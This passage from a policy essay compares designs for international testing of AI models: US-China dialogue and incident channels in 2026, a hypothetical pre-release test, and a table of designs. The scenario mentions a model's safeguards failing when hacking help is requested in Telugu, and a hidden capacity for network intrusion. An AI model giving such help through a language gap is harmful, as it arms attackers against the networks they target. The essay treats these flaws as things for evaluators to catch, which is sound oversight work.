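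The United States has also resisted central bodies that China did not help propose. In 2018 Canada and France suggested an international panel on AI. The G7 rejected it the next year because the United States objected, and the idea moved to the OECD. It became a looser partnership with 15 founding members, and in 2024 the partnership merged its work with the OECD's.

The American and Chinese governments moved closer in the autumn of 2026, though mostly on matters other than testing. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that they held their first AI dialogue in September, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. After a state visit later that week, they announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical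 except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" and the Chinese wrote "AI".

The U.S. Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted a channel for the United States and China to warn each other promptly about serious incidents involving their own models. By mid-November neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for cooperation on safety and Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI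 decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Exchanging warnings and military promises is a much smaller step than letting a rival's inspectors examine an unreleased model. Still, an incident channel could lead to some technical cooperation, because the two sides will need to agree on what counts as a serious incident. They could also test the same open-weight model on the same tasks and compare logs. Anyone can download such a model, so neither side would have to reveal a company's secrets, though each might still want to keep its best test methods private.

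A testing body without China would be incomplete but useful. It could test American closed models before release, if Washington agreed, and Chinese open-weight models after release. Because Chinese models match American ones within months, tests of the leading American models would also give some warning of what anyone might soon be able to download. This arrangement would work less well if Chinese developers caught up or stopped releasing their weights. The body also couldn't enforce a common limit on risk, because Chinese developers could ignore it and American ones would resent it.

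Without the United States, a testing body would be of little use before models are released, because it would have no early access to most of the leading closed models. The IAEA keeps powerful countries involved partly by reserving board seats for those with the most advanced nuclear technology. An AI body could do something similar, but this would give the countries it most needs to inspect a large say in the inspections.

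### One release under three designs

Suppose an American developer plans to launch a closed model in four weeks and hasn't noticed two flaws in it. Given enough computing power, the model can break into a well-defended network, and its safeguards fail when someone asks for hacking help in Telugu. A thorough hacking test takes an institute two weeks.

Under the present Network, the White House asks for American tests first. The American centre tests the model for the first two weeks and UK AISI for the next two. They build similar test environments and separately ask the developer for a version without refusals, so they duplicate much of the work. With the earlier miss rates and a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both miss the network attack is still about 20%. If UK AISI finds it on the last day, the developer has to delay the launch or release the model with a known danger. Neither institute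 tests the model in Telugu. Singapore gets the model when the public does and finds the flaw in that language two weeks later, by which time anyone could have exploited it.

Under mutual recognition, the American centre tests for two weeks, lawyers and the developer take a week to clear the records, and the British spend the last week reading them. This avoids repeating the hacking test, but the chance of missing the network attack stays close to 30% because reading logs can't replace a second test. Telugu is a bigger problem than before if the agreement covers safeguards as well as hacking ability, because Singapore has then accepted the American report and may not test the model at all. Under a narrower agreement, Singapore could still test it.

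An agency with full powers sends hackers and Telugu speakers to test the model for three weeks. They find the language flaw before release. They may also find the network attack, but if they give the model too little computing power, no outside team will notice. Their report goes to a board of governments that meets once a month, so it waits two weeks on average. The decision comes a week after the planned launch, or later if an important member objects. The American government probably also runs its own test, as it makes its own checks on foreign aviation regulators, so some duplication remains.

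If the developer cancelled the launch and used the model only inside the company, the agency would work best of the three designs, because its inspectors would still have a right to see the model. Under the other two, the developer could stop offering it for testing. This assumes that the United States had agreed to let the inspectors in.

Smaller changes could also fix some of the problems in the example. A stronger network of institutes could start the American and British tests on the same day, leaving two weeks for corrections. One of those teams could also run Singapore's Telugu prompts.

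### How the designs compare

| Design | Main gain | Main weakness | Without the United States | Without China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present Network | Already exists, and one institute's failure doesn't stop the others | Access depends on developers and their home governments | Loses early access to most leading closed models | Works now, with Chinese models tested after release |
| Stronger network with reserved access | Developers no longer choose the foreign tester | Promises are voluntary | Little left to reserve | Works |
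| Mutual recognition | Saves repeated work | One lenient or mistaken report spreads to every member | Saves work mainly on public models | Works among the members |
| Lead institute for each risk | Builds deep expertise | A risk goes untested if its lead loses access | Leads can't see most leading models early | Works, with Chinese models tested after release |
| Certification of countries | Checks whether governments supervise their developers | Depends on countries' willingness to restrict trade | Others would have to shut out American AI or back down | Possible as a club, but Chinese developers face weaker pressure |
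| Agency modelled on the IAEA | Could inspect models that never go on sale | Slow to create, and a single point of failure | Could inspect few frontier developers | Could inspect American developers, but they would have a strong reason to object |
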